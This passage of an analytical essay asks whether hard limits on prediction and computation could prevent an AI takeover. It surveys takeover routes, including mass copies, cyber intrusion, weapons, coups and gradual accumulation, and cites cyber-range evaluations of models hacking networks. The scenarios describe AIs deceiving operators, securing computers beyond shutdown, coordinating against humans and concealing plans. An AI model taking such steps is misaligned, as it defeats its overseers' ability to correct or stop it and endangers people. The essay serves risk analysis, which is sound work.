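# Limits on knowledge, prediction and computation, and whether they could rule out an AI takeover

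## What must a limit on intelligence show to rule out an AI takeover?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems gain lasting control over the world against the will of humanity. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales describes it as AI systems seizing power in a way that leads to human disempowerment. He separates the question of how AI systems might come to hold power from the question of what else must be true for their gain to leave humans without power. This power is mostly hard power, the ability to compel others through force or through control of territory, infrastructure and resources, rather than to influence them by attraction. An AI that millions of people admired and consulted would have influence, but it would not have taken over until it could keep its position against people who wanted to remove it.

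Discussions of takeover usually concern a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms humans, including large groups of experts, at nearly all cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), illustrates the scale with a hypothetical system. It would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and it would need perhaps a tenth of the time.

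In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) reduce the argument that AI will destroy humanity to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Each way for one of the premises to fail is a "survival story". In the story called Technical Plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from ever becoming extremely powerful. If some things are beyond the reach of every mind, however intelligent, that limit might be the most durable barrier of this kind, because no later discovery could remove it.

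In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature at one instant and could calculate the entire future from them. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) think people often tacitly assume that a superintelligence would have practically unbounded power. They trace part of this assumption to Laplace's idea of a predictable world, and they look for exceptions to that predictability.

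### Skill ceilings and headroom

The skill ceiling of a task is the best performance any agent could reach at it. Headroom is the gap between the best human performance and that ceiling. Three games that AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses as examples show how much the relationship between skill ceiling and headroom can vary.

In tic-tac-toe, almost everyone learns as a child how to force a draw. Humans are already at the ceiling, so a superintelligence playing by the rules could do no better. In chess, the strongest program has been better than the strongest human since 1997, so the ceiling must lie well above human play. In pinball, the ceiling on planning the next shot is low for everybody because the ball's motion is chaotic. Tiny differences at the start grow until they make any forecast useless, and after more than a few bounces no player of any intelligence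 could say where the ball will arrive. A machine could still beat a human, but only through faster reactions or by steering the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the board.

A task may have little headroom because it is too easy or because it is too hard. Nobody thinks humans are already perfect at politics and war, so if the tasks a takeover depends on have little headroom, it must be because they are too hard, like pinball.

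AI Impacts also explains that humans would be at only a modest disadvantage against a superintelligence if they are close to the highest possible level in many important skills, perhaps with help from specialised AI tools, but at a serious disadvantage if they are far below it.

### The three premises

An argument from limits to the impossibility of takeover needs three premises:

1. There is a hard limit: a bound that holds for every possible agent in our universe, however intelligent.
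2. The limit binds not far above human ability.
3. Every route to takeover requires ability beyond the limit.

If all these conditions are met, they do rule out a takeover. The existence of a hard limit is by far the easiest to establish, but on its own it proves nothing about takeover. In chess, for example, a player would have to search the whole tree of possible games to be certain of playing perfectly, and the tree is too large for even a very advanced computer. Genewein and colleagues conclude that no superintelligence will ever play provably perfect chess. Yet a program on an ordinary phone can beat the world champion, and the limit is so far above human play that it will never help a human opponent.

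Whether a limit binds close to human ability depends a good deal on how human ability is measured. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that the human level changes, because the relevant rivals of an advanced AI are humans with the best AI tools of their day. That favours the humans. But she also thinks the outcome of a struggle for power probably depends on each side's total cognitive labour. AI systems that together were slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but systems equal to a million present-day civilisations probably could.

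To rule out an AI takeover, a limit on intelligence would have to apply to groups of AIs as well as to individual systems. Even if no individual AI could ever think better than a talented human, its operators could run a great many copies at high speed and have them share what they learn. Genewein and colleagues take seriously a scenario in which individual systems level off near the human level, but computing power continues to grow and organisations of millions of AIs come to outperform any organisation of people. They leave open how many kinds of problem such groups could handle.

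The most important word in the third premise is "every". An AI might conceivably gain power through weapons, money, computer networks or persuasion, and a limit that closed one of these routes would leave the others open. Ruling out takeover requires closing all of them, so a critic can defeat the argument by finding one that remains open. That would not show that takeover is likely, or even possible, because human defences might stop an AI even if the laws of nature did not.

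### Hard limits and bottlenecks

Much of what people call a limit on AI is a bottleneck, which slows progress or makes it more expensive but does not prevent it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) lists the ceilings at which AI might stall while AI systems are improving their own successors. The highest are the limits of intelligence itself. Even an optimal reasoner would need experiments to learn, could lose a sufficiently unbalanced game, and might face unsolvable prediction problems involving chaotic systems or other agents. The next are limits of resources, since the Solar System has only one of the galaxy's some 200 billion stars and expansion beyond it would be slow. The remaining ceilings belong to particular technologies. They include the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, the information missing from the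 available training data, and any defects the first AI passes on to its successors.

Only the first limit on this list, and perhaps the one on resources, would hold for every agent. A new kind of chip or learning method could lift the others. Ord warns against assuming that self-improvement would continue all the way to the limits of intelligence, since it might stop well short of them. AI could therefore stall below the level needed for a takeover even if no hard limit stopped it. That would make people safer, but only as long as nobody found a way around the obstacle.

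A bottleneck can ease quickly. For example, one of the seven that Genewein and colleagues discuss is that research tends to get harder as a field matures. They cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that sustaining Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, now takes about eighteen times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training those researchers takes a society decades. An operator who already has an AI that can do the work could run twenty times as many copies within hours by taking computers off other jobs, or within weeks by installing new ones. The copies would still have to carry out experiments, so that part of the bottleneck would remain.

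### The known limitations of a superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues also give a table of six limitations that they regard as fundamental: physics, real time, physical manipulation, ignorance, complexity and logic. Some of these limits are much closer than others to anything humans do.

The limits from physics are the firmest. No signal travels faster than light. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature; at room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Bremermann's limit restricts a kilogram of matter to roughly 10⁵⁰ bits of computation per second, and the Bekenstein bound restricts the information that a finite region with finite energy can contain. These limits are also extremely remote. AI Impacts cites an informal poll in which most experts thought that modelling a human brain would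 take between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ operations per second. Bremermann's limit is at least twenty-five powers of ten higher, a gap so large that the difference between an operation and a bit hardly matters.

The table lists two theorems under logic. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms that is rich enough for arithmetic and that a machine could list leaves some true statements unprovable. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. Both theorems apply to humans as much as to machines, and neither has kept humans from acquiring power over one another. Complexity theory sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. For some of these problems, every known method becomes impractically slow as the problem grows, but many of the theorems are worst-case results, which concern the hardest instances of a problem and may have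 little bearing on typical ones. Genewein and colleagues note that approximate solutions often perform well with a small fraction of the computation needed in the worst case.

The other three entries concern the world outside the computer. Where no simulation is precise enough to replace them, experiments on weather, living organisms, economies and societies can go only as fast as the systems being studied. Some logically possible arrangements of matter cannot exist within finite space and energy, and those that can still take time and materials to build. Finally, every agent works from incomplete knowledge and measurements of finite precision, which restricts what it can predict and control.

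Ignorance and the constraints on experiment and construction are the most likely sources of a limit not far above human ability, since they already hold humans back every day. But the constraints on experiment and construction mostly make plans slower and more expensive. A plan to take power that needs ten years of laboratory work is still possible, though the delay may give people time to notice it. Some missing information, however, may stay missing no matter how long an agent waits, and most of the serious arguments for limits depend on ignorance.

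Genewein and colleagues caution that the limitations in the table do not readily show whether a superintelligence could achieve a specific goal, such as curing ageing, simulating a full human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate. Seizing power is a similarly specific goal. They add that the fundamental limits may leave "quite some slack" above what practical systems can do. To produce a negative result of practical use, they say, theorists would have to identify problems that are hard to solve even approximately, and current theory has much less to offer about those. They think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least for groups of AIs.

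### Limits on one task and limits on general capability

A ceiling on one task is weak evidence of a ceiling on another. Nobody can forecast the weather in detail a month ahead, but that is no reason to think nobody can break into a bank's computers. Theorists can define a ceiling on general capability as the average score of an idealised agent called AIXI over all computable tasks, but no computer can run AIXI, and its score is far above any level relevant to a takeover. Anyone looking for limits that might matter therefore has to collect them task by task and compare them with what a takeover would involve.

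People who think that limits offer protection make claims of very different strengths. Heninger and Johnson accept that many tasks leave ample room to outperform humans, and argue only that chaos in the brain may make parts of human behaviour unpredictable to any agent, which would make people harder to manipulate. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence helps less over long horizons than over short ones, so humans with specialised AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, makes the strongest claims, in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He holds that intelligence has many dimensions, all of them finite, that no amount of thought can replace experiments, and that humans may already be at or near the maximum. He supports that last claim with little more than the question of how anyone knows otherwise.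 In chess, at least, humans have been known to be below the maximum since 1997, when a computer beat the world champion.

Grace guesses that there is a lot of room to improve on human abilities, but doubts that greater intelligence reliably outweighs money, allies and legal standing. By contrast, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect that after a period of rapid self-improvement, AI's total cognitive capability would far exceed humanity's, and they count takeover among the major risks.

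The most direct objection to the argument from limits came from the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in a comment on Heninger's essay *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*. He observed that professional players score highly by keeping the ball where its motion is predictable, so a limit on prediction is not a limit on the score. Another commenter wrote that "the AI doesn't need to beat physics, it just needs to beat humans." A reader of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* made a similar point about planning, that a capable system would choose plans that do not depend on predicting the unpredictable. These replies accept the hard limit but dispute the third premise. To answer them, a defender of the argument would have to find an unpredictable step that no plan for gaining power could avoid.

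## How capable would an AI have to be to seize power?

The ability an AI would need to seize power depends on how many copies of it are running, what they already control, whether they cooperate, and who opposes them, so there is no fixed level of intelligence at which a takeover becomes possible. Hundreds of millions of AIs with roughly human abilities might succeed if they worked together and most other AI systems joined them. A single AI that started with no resources might fail even if it were far cleverer than any person, particularly if its opponents had AI systems almost as capable.

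Intelligence is the ability to work out which actions would achieve a goal, while power is the ability to achieve it even when others resist. A general may know how to win a battle and still lose it for lack of soldiers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats capability as only one of the conditions for a catastrophe caused by an autonomous AI. The system would also need autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence and strategic competence, and the safeguards against it would have to be weak. The paper adds that an AI could be hard to control without surpassing humans at everything, because more limited systems can also be dangerous if people deploy them widely or let them make important decisions.

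### Five routes to power

Most takeover scenarios follow one of five routes or combine several of them.

AI systems might be able to seize power through numbers alone. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems want to overthrow humanity, that they coordinate to do it, and that none of them is much cleverer than a talented person. Training such a system takes far more computation than running it. If training takes *C* units of computation and running one copy for a year takes *c*, the computers that trained the system can afterwards run *C*/*c* copies for a year. Using estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra, and assuming that the first human-level system arrives around 2036, Karnofsky calculates that there could be several hundred million copies. That is equal to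 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population and more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the computers they had.

The real ratio might be much lower for systems that use a lot of computation on each task. But even a hundredth of Karnofsky's figure would be several million skilled workers who could work around the clock. Their greatest weakness is that people could switch off the servers, so before acting openly the AIs would need computers that nobody could easily shut down. Karnofsky thinks they could get them with the help of human allies, by deceiving the companies that run them, or through a deal with a government.

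Cyber operations could give an AI money, information and control of other people's computers. They require skill at finding weaknesses in software and at keeping access without being noticed. To turn this access into hard power, the AI would still have to use it to control something physical, such as weapons or infrastructure, or something else that people could not do without.

The route that most resembles science fiction is inventing new weapons or other technologies. Karnofsky summarises an older argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that AIs with "cognitive superpowers" could, among other things, design weapons that are quick and cheap to build but strong enough to defeat human armies. This route requires the most original science, as well as materials, factories, and people or robots to work in them. It is uncertain how much of the science an AI could do without experiments, and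 it would be rash to rely on an untested weapon for a takeover.

An AI might also gain power through a human coup, either by helping a group that wanted to seize a state or by using the group for its own ends. It would have to judge what a few powerful people wanted, whom they trusted and how far it could persuade them. Outsiders have profited from other people's coups before. In 1757 Robert Clive of the British East India Company won the Battle of Plassey after Mir Jafar, who commanded the Bengal ruler's army, agreed to change sides. Mir Jafar got the throne, but within a decade the Company had the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

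AI systems could also gain resources and authority gradually, because people found it profitable or convenient to hand them over. Sienicki and Sienicki divide this process into three parts: people transfer important decisions to AI, their ability to influence events erodes, and they lose any realistic way to get that ability back. Delegation alone does not amount to disempowerment, since people who can still overrule or replace a system have given up little. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, a researcher who helped write "Gradual Disempowerment" says that humanity could lose all its power either suddenly or gradually, and that this could be more likely than not. Under the definition of takeover used here, the deciding question would be whether the AI systems could refuse when people wanted their authority back.

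### How much foresight the routes require

The routes differ greatly in how much knowledge and prediction they require. Nobody has measured these requirements, so the entries in the table are rough inferences from what each route involves.

| Route | Main abilities | What the AI must know in advance | How far ahead it must predict | What it can correct along the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vast numbers of human-level AIs | Expert work on a huge scale, coordination between copies, protection from shutdown | Who controls the computers, and whether the other copies will cooperate | Weeks or months while numbers grow, days once the conflict is open | Almost everything before the conflict is open, unless people discover the plan |
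| Cyber operations | Finding and using weaknesses in software, avoiding detection | Little about the network, which it can explore; more about how defenders respond | Hours to weeks | Failed attempts, unless they alert the defenders |
| New weapons or technology | Original research, engineering, manufacturing | Whether the technology works outside the laboratory, and whether opponents can counter it | Years for supplies and construction, but only in outline | Designs and prototypes before use, very little afterwards |
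| Human coup | Judging loyalties, secrecy, planning | Which officials and military units will obey, resist or wait | Months in outline, days in detail | The choice of allies and timing beforehand, little on the day |
| Gradual accumulation | Being useful, winning economic competition, making replacement costly | Little beyond the next opportunity | Months at a time, over many years | Nearly every step |

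Some of these routes take years, but none obviously requires a detailed forecast of world events that far ahead. Similarly, a company can spend ten years developing an aircraft without knowing who will be in government when it first flies, as long as it can adjust its plans when conditions change.

The hardest thing for the AIs to know is probably how people would respond to an open attempt to seize power. Karnofsky compares the AIs to a population on the eve of a revolution, which mostly avoids hopeless, isolated attacks until it sees a chance to act together. The AIs would only have to recognise that chance when it came, not predict its date years beforehand. But they would have to judge it well, because a failed attempt would reveal their aims. Karnofsky expects that scattered incidents would not make the world give up AI. That is plausible for small incidents, but a serious attempt that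 nearly succeeded might well lead governments to shut down whole data centres.

Unpredictability could protect people by making an open attempt to seize power too risky for an AI, but this protection weakens as the AI becomes more powerful. An army that outnumbers its opponent by ten to one does not need to know where the opponent will attack. Similarly, an AI that already ran most of the world's factories and communications would have a large margin for error. An AI that could not predict the outcome of a conflict might wait and collect more resources until the prediction mattered less. Waiting would also be risky, because people might discover its plans or replace it with a newer system.

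Human governments have stayed in power for a long time without foreseeing events centuries ahead, by dealing with revolts and shortages as they arise. An AI in control could do the same, so it could meet the requirement that control be lasting without such foresight. Whether greater intelligence would also help it make good plans over decades matters less if it can keep correcting them.

### Conquests by small forces

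People sometimes assume that to take over the world, an AI would have to be stronger than everyone else combined. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argues against this in *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*. His examples are three conquests from the early sixteenth century:

- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about a thousandth as many troops as the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, could muster, and the Aztec empire fell within a few years.
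- Francisco Pizarro captured the emperor of the Incas and then took over the largest empire in South America.
- Afonso de Albuquerque set out to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, a small country with no obvious technological lead over the region's great powers. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and he had largely completed the plan by 1513.

Kokotajlo thinks that technology explains only part of this success. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home. He suggests that they would have lacked the invaders' skill in strategy and diplomacy, which came from experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had been capturing ports along the African coast for about a century. Their opponents had never dealt with anything similar.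 On this view, an AI would only have to be about as cunning relative to its enemies as these men were relative to theirs. It would not need miraculous weapons or the ability to talk anyone into anything.

Many readers objected that disease was the main cause of the conquests in the Americas, where smallpox and other Old World infections killed enormous numbers of people. Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Afonso. He also estimated that it could not have reduced the strength of the American empires by more than about 90 per cent, which would turn odds of a thousand to one into odds of a hundred to one. His critics countered that a society that loses nine-tenths of its people loses much more than nine-tenths of its strength, because its chain of command collapses and the survivors can no longer act together. Kokotajlo at first conceded that his conclusion might hold only in times of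 chaos and disruption, but he withdrew the concession after reading three long histories of the period. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that his overall opinion had not changed.

The critics' point about coordination seems right, and it matters for AI too. A takeover attempt during a pandemic, a war or a financial collapse would face weaker opposition than one in ordinary times. If the precedents apply only to periods of chaos, an AI would have to wait for such a period or cause one.

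A second group of critics thinks the technological advantage was large rather than modest. The Aztecs and Incas had no steel weapons, guns or horses, and small groups of Spanish cavalry routed thousands of soldiers who had never learned to fight them. Afonso's opponents did have guns, but sailing technology may have given the Portuguese an important advantage at sea. To the extent that these critics are right, the conquests are evidence that a large advantage in weapons can make up for small numbers, which is much less surprising than Kokotajlo's conclusion.

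The conquerors also relied on local allies, who by one of Kokotajlo's estimates made up 98 per cent of Cortés's army. Other Mexicans did most of the fighting, so it is misleading to say that a few hundred Spaniards defeated an empire. The precedent is still just as worrying. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a war between humans and other humans with AI advisers, instead of a war between humans and robots. In this scenario, the side with AI advisers wins, and by the end the advisers have become the real rulers and use the people who obey them to suppress those who do not. But Cortés could recruit allies only because the Aztecs already had many enemies, and an AI would need similar divisions among its opponents. Cortés was also a human being who could make familiar kinds of promises.

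Luck is harder to assess, because many commanders have been ambitious and historians write mostly about the ones who won. Kokotajlo answers that three such successes, by men from one small region within a few decades, are unlikely to be a coincidence, and that there was no long series of similar attempts that failed. But he has admitted to a vague worry that the conquistadors simply got lucky. Three cases chosen because they succeeded can show that a small force sometimes conquers a large one, but they don't show how likely that is.

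Cortés's campaign also suggests that a conqueror can win without predicting the course of the war. In 1520 the Aztecs drove him out of Tenochtitlan with heavy losses. He retreated to his allies, rebuilt his army and captured the city the following year. Nothing indicates that he had foreseen this. He won because he could recover from a disaster and because his opponents failed to finish him off while they had the chance.

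### Advantage over whom?

Not every country that faced a stronger invader lost. In the 1850s Japan confronted Western powers with far better ships and guns, and it kept its independence by rapidly modernising its economy and army. The Western powers' absolute ability mattered less than their lead over Japan, which Japan was able to reduce.

To seize power, an AI would have to be sufficiently better at strategy or engineering, or sufficiently better supplied, than whoever tried to stop it. It would not have to reach any particular absolute standard. Hard limits apply to both sides. If nobody can predict the course of a war beyond the first week, that limits the generals who oppose the AI as well as the AI itself. Such a limit helps humans only if it takes away an advantage that the AI would otherwise have had.

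This can happen when a task has little room for improvement. If strategy were such a task, the outcome of a conflict would depend more on numbers, weapons and money. People currently control nearly all of those, so a low skill ceiling would favour them. It would not help them much once hundreds of millions of AIs had joined the economy, or once AIs had gradually accumulated these resources over decades.

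Sienicki and Sienicki express the comparison as a gap:

*G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*)

Here *C*<sub>AI</sub> stands for the capabilities of AI systems that have important consequences at time *t*, and *C*<sub>control</sub> for the combined ability of developers, governments and technical systems to understand, monitor, restrain and interrupt them. The two quantities have no common scale, so nobody can use the formula to calculate a risk. But it shows that rapid progress in AI need not widen the gap if control improves just as quickly. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that a widening gap may still leave an adequate margin of safety, and that a constant gap may already be too large.

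Some of the improvement in control would come from AI itself. If defenders have AI systems almost as capable as the attacker's, humans would not have to face a superintelligence unaided. Karnofsky considers the objection that this would create a balance of power in which nobody could bring down civilisation. He finds the objection reasonable for many stories about new military technology, but not for his own scenario. In that scenario, the AIs have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate against them, so the defenders' AI systems would be part of the attack.

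His answer depends heavily on this coordination, which he assumes rather than argues for. AIs from competing developers might have different goals, and each might prefer to expose the others' plans. Copies of the same system could coordinate more easily, since their training would have given them the same goals. If only one developer's systems turned against people, the defenders could still use other developers' systems. The number of AIs that would take part in a takeover may therefore matter more than the intelligence of the best one.

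### Evidence from cyber operations

Of the possible routes to seizing power, cyber operations offer the most direct evidence of what current AI can do. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether advanced models can plan and carry out a whole attack on their own in simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended company network and requires a 32-step attack. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

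The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research. As Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports, a security firm helped to build it and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier ranges had contained a weak route that the builders had planted for models to find, but this one did not. The institute published the results on 1 December 2026:

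| Model (all from OpenAI) | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models found ways in that the institute's staff had not intended, without any human help. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, behaviour that the institute had not seen in its ranges before. The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that threshold by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

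Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes in detail how the test differed from a real attack. The institute disabled the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with hacking. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended. The models had no passwords, but they started in roughly the position of an intruder who already has a foothold. The network was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users.

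The most important omission was a security team. The models did not have to know the network in advance because they could explore it by trial and error, with nobody there to notice their mistakes. Against active defenders, a failed attempt might set off an alarm and end the operation. The test therefore measured how well the models could find a way through the network, but not whether they could avoid detection or keep their access afterwards.

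The extra starting access may matter less, because initial access is evidently not always hard to get. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in the summer of 2026, during security tests, AI models built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into real systems. Most of them got in by basic means, including reusing exposed passwords and other credentials. The institute regards its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", since passing a test does not show the most a model can do.

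Some targets are still beyond these models. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested the model on real software and hardware. The model succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, but on none in the highest category, "Elite". The older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 17 per cent of the hard challenges. Treating the Elite category as a hard limit would be unwise, because a range that was supposed to challenge models for some time was beaten at the first attempt.

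Defenders can use the same abilities to find and repair flaws. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month. No general method can prove every program secure, but each repair removes one way for attackers to get in. But Dave Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre warned in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers, and that attacks would probably increase as a result.

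*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that by late November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a clear increase since September in attacks using AI. The attacks exploited only familiar weaknesses. AI made them faster, cheaper and more persistent, but it gave attackers no new abilities. For now, well-run organisations can still protect themselves against most of what attackers do, although the models that solved Zero Energy could do considerably more than attackers currently do.

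The balance also depends on how quickly capable models spread. In evaluations in 2025, the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were six to ten months behind the leading models in cyber ability. It later measured a smaller gap, but warned that open models might not match the most recent advances as quickly. A short lag would prevent any one AI from keeping a long lead. But it would also give attackers, as well as defenders, capable models sooner, and eight months was enough for the best models to progress from breaking into a weakly defended network to breaking into a hardened one.

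A model that can break into a company's systems has shown only one of the abilities that a takeover requires. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step from an initial failure to a permanent loss of human power needs its own evidence, and they warn against treating exceptional performance on a cognitive task as proof of the whole sequence. The cyber results support the claim that AI could gain access to many systems, but they are not evidence that it could hold territory or stop people from disconnecting the machines.

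### The sceptical case from extinction

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied the most extreme form of the sceptics' question, whether AI could kill every human being. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, worked on the study with an engineer and a mathematician, and describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. They then tried to disprove this by looking for scenarios involving nuclear war, disease and climate change.

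The team thought that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Disease came closer to causing extinction, but a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand could eventually restore the population. The team concluded that causing extinction would be immensely difficult but possible, either through engineered pandemics or through a huge release of greenhouse gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide. To succeed, an AI would need the objective of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to hide its actions and persuade people to help, and the ability to keep operating after human society had collapsed.

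These findings are good evidence that extinction is hard, but a takeover requires less, since it could leave billions of people alive. A disaster that destroyed every government and army would not meet the RAND team's test if a million people survived, even though those people might never regain control of the world. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that humans would probably not recover control once they had lost it, and that an AI would then have billions of years to do whatever it wanted with them. The difficulty of killing the last survivors would therefore hardly matter. That seems correct, but the argument takes for granted that the AI gains control, and how it would do so is in dispute here.

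Two of the RAND team's requirements apply to that step almost unchanged. The AI would need control of physical systems, and it would probably need human help and concealment until it had that control. Grace's doubt that intelligence reliably outweighs money, allies and legal standing applies most strongly at this stage, when people still own the computers and can refuse to cooperate.

An AI would need to be less self-sufficient to take over than to survive human extinction. Computers need electricity, cooling, repairs and eventually new chips, all of which depend today on millions of workers. An AI that killed those workers would soon stop running unless it had robots to replace them. It could instead rule them and pay or force them to keep working, as human rulers have done. But the workers could strike or sabotage the machinery, so people would keep some power over the AI until robots could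 do the essential jobs.

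## How much can an agent learn without doing experiments?

An AI may lack facts it needs to design a new weapon or judge how an army would respond to a coup. It could look for them by thinking harder about the data it already has, or by collecting more. It can think in private, and faster with more computers, but experiments take time and equipment, and other people may notice them. The more an AI could learn through thought alone, the less the slowness of experiments would protect people from a takeover.

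### Induction and the no-free-lunch theorems

All learning from data assumes that nature will keep behaving as it has, and data cannot prove that assumption. In the eighteenth century, the philosopher David Hume pointed out that the sun having risen every day so far does not logically guarantee that it will rise tomorrow. The only evidence that nature will stay regular is that it has been regular until now. This problem, called the problem of induction, is a hard limit that applies to every possible agent, but people have still been able to build bridges and win wars.

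The no-free-lunch theorems are a mathematical version of a similar worry. The computer scientist David Wolpert proved them in the 1990s, some with William Macready. Suppose an agent has seen the bits 1, 1, 1 and must predict the fourth. If all sequences of four bits are equally likely, then 1110 and 1111 are equally likely, and the agent will be right half the time whatever rule it uses. The same holds for longer sequences. Averaged over all possible worlds with equal weight, every method of predicting unseen data does only as well as guessing.

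These theorems do not rule out general intelligence, because they average over every sequence with equal weight, and almost all sequences are noise. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length have a description more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. The actual world is full of patterns, such as planets keeping to their orbits and people sleeping at night, and a learner that expects such regularities will do far better here than one that does not. The theorems show only that every learner must favour some patterns over others before it sees any data.

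### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a very general way to choose which patterns to favour, which is to prefer simple ones. For a sequence of bits, his method works like this:

1. Treat every computer program that could generate a sequence as a hypothesis about where the data come from.
2. Give a program that is *L* bits long a starting weight of 2<sup>−*L*</sup>, so that each extra bit halves the weight.
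3. As data arrive, discard every program whose output does not match them.
4. Predict the next bit by a weighted vote of the programs that remain.

The method needs remarkably little data. Let *p<sub>t</sub>* be the true probability that bit number *t* is a 1, given all the earlier bits, and let *m<sub>t</sub>* be the probability that the method assigns to it. If some program can compute the true probabilities, then the total expected squared error over the whole infinite sequence has a fixed bound:

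∑ E[(*m<sub>t</sub>* − *p<sub>t</sub>*)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × *K*

Here *K* is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that computes those probabilities. For *K* = 1,000, the bound is about 347. It applies to the total over all predictions, so even if the method makes predictions for ever, on average fewer than 35,000 of them will miss the true probability by more than 0.1.

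This is less impressive than it sounds, partly because the bound limits how far the predictions are from the true probability, not from the outcome. If the bits come from a fair coin, the method soon learns to answer "50 per cent", and no amount of further data will help it guess the next toss. *K* also has to cover everything that shapes the data. For a video of a garden, that includes the position of the camera, the shape of each leaf and the weather, as well as the laws of physics, so *K* would be far larger than 1,000.

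Averaged over all computable environments, no method makes fewer mistakes than Solomonoff induction, so Genewein and colleagues use it to characterise the greatest data efficiency any intelligence could have. No computer can carry it out exactly. Finding the programs that match the data would require knowing which of infinitely many programs ever produce any output, which Turing's halting theorem rules out. Approximations improve with more computing power, but the crude ones need rapidly growing amounts of it for small gains.

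In 2006 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, proved that no simple program can replace the method. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of what the predictor predicts, so it gets every bit wrong. The sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, because a program can generate it by running the predictor and reversing each prediction. A predictor that can learn all sequences up to complexity *n* must therefore have a complexity of roughly *n* or more. This result is discouraging for anyone hoping for a one-page formula for intelligence, but it is a much weaker obstacle to current AI, whose models contain billions of numbers learned from data.

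Solomonoff's method only observes, but AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised around 2000, also acts. It treats every computable environment as a possibility, again giving simpler ones more weight. It calculates how much reward each course of action would earn on average across them, takes the first step of the best one, observes the result, adjusts the weights and starts again. Like Solomonoff's method, AIXI is uncomputable. Genewein and colleagues explain that it needs no separate instruction to explore, because it already does experiments whenever it expects the information to add more to later rewards than the experiment gives up.

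### Why observation alone often cannot settle causes

An ideal reasoner would still need experiments because data from watching often cannot show what causes what. Suppose that a hospital has records of a hundred patients:

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
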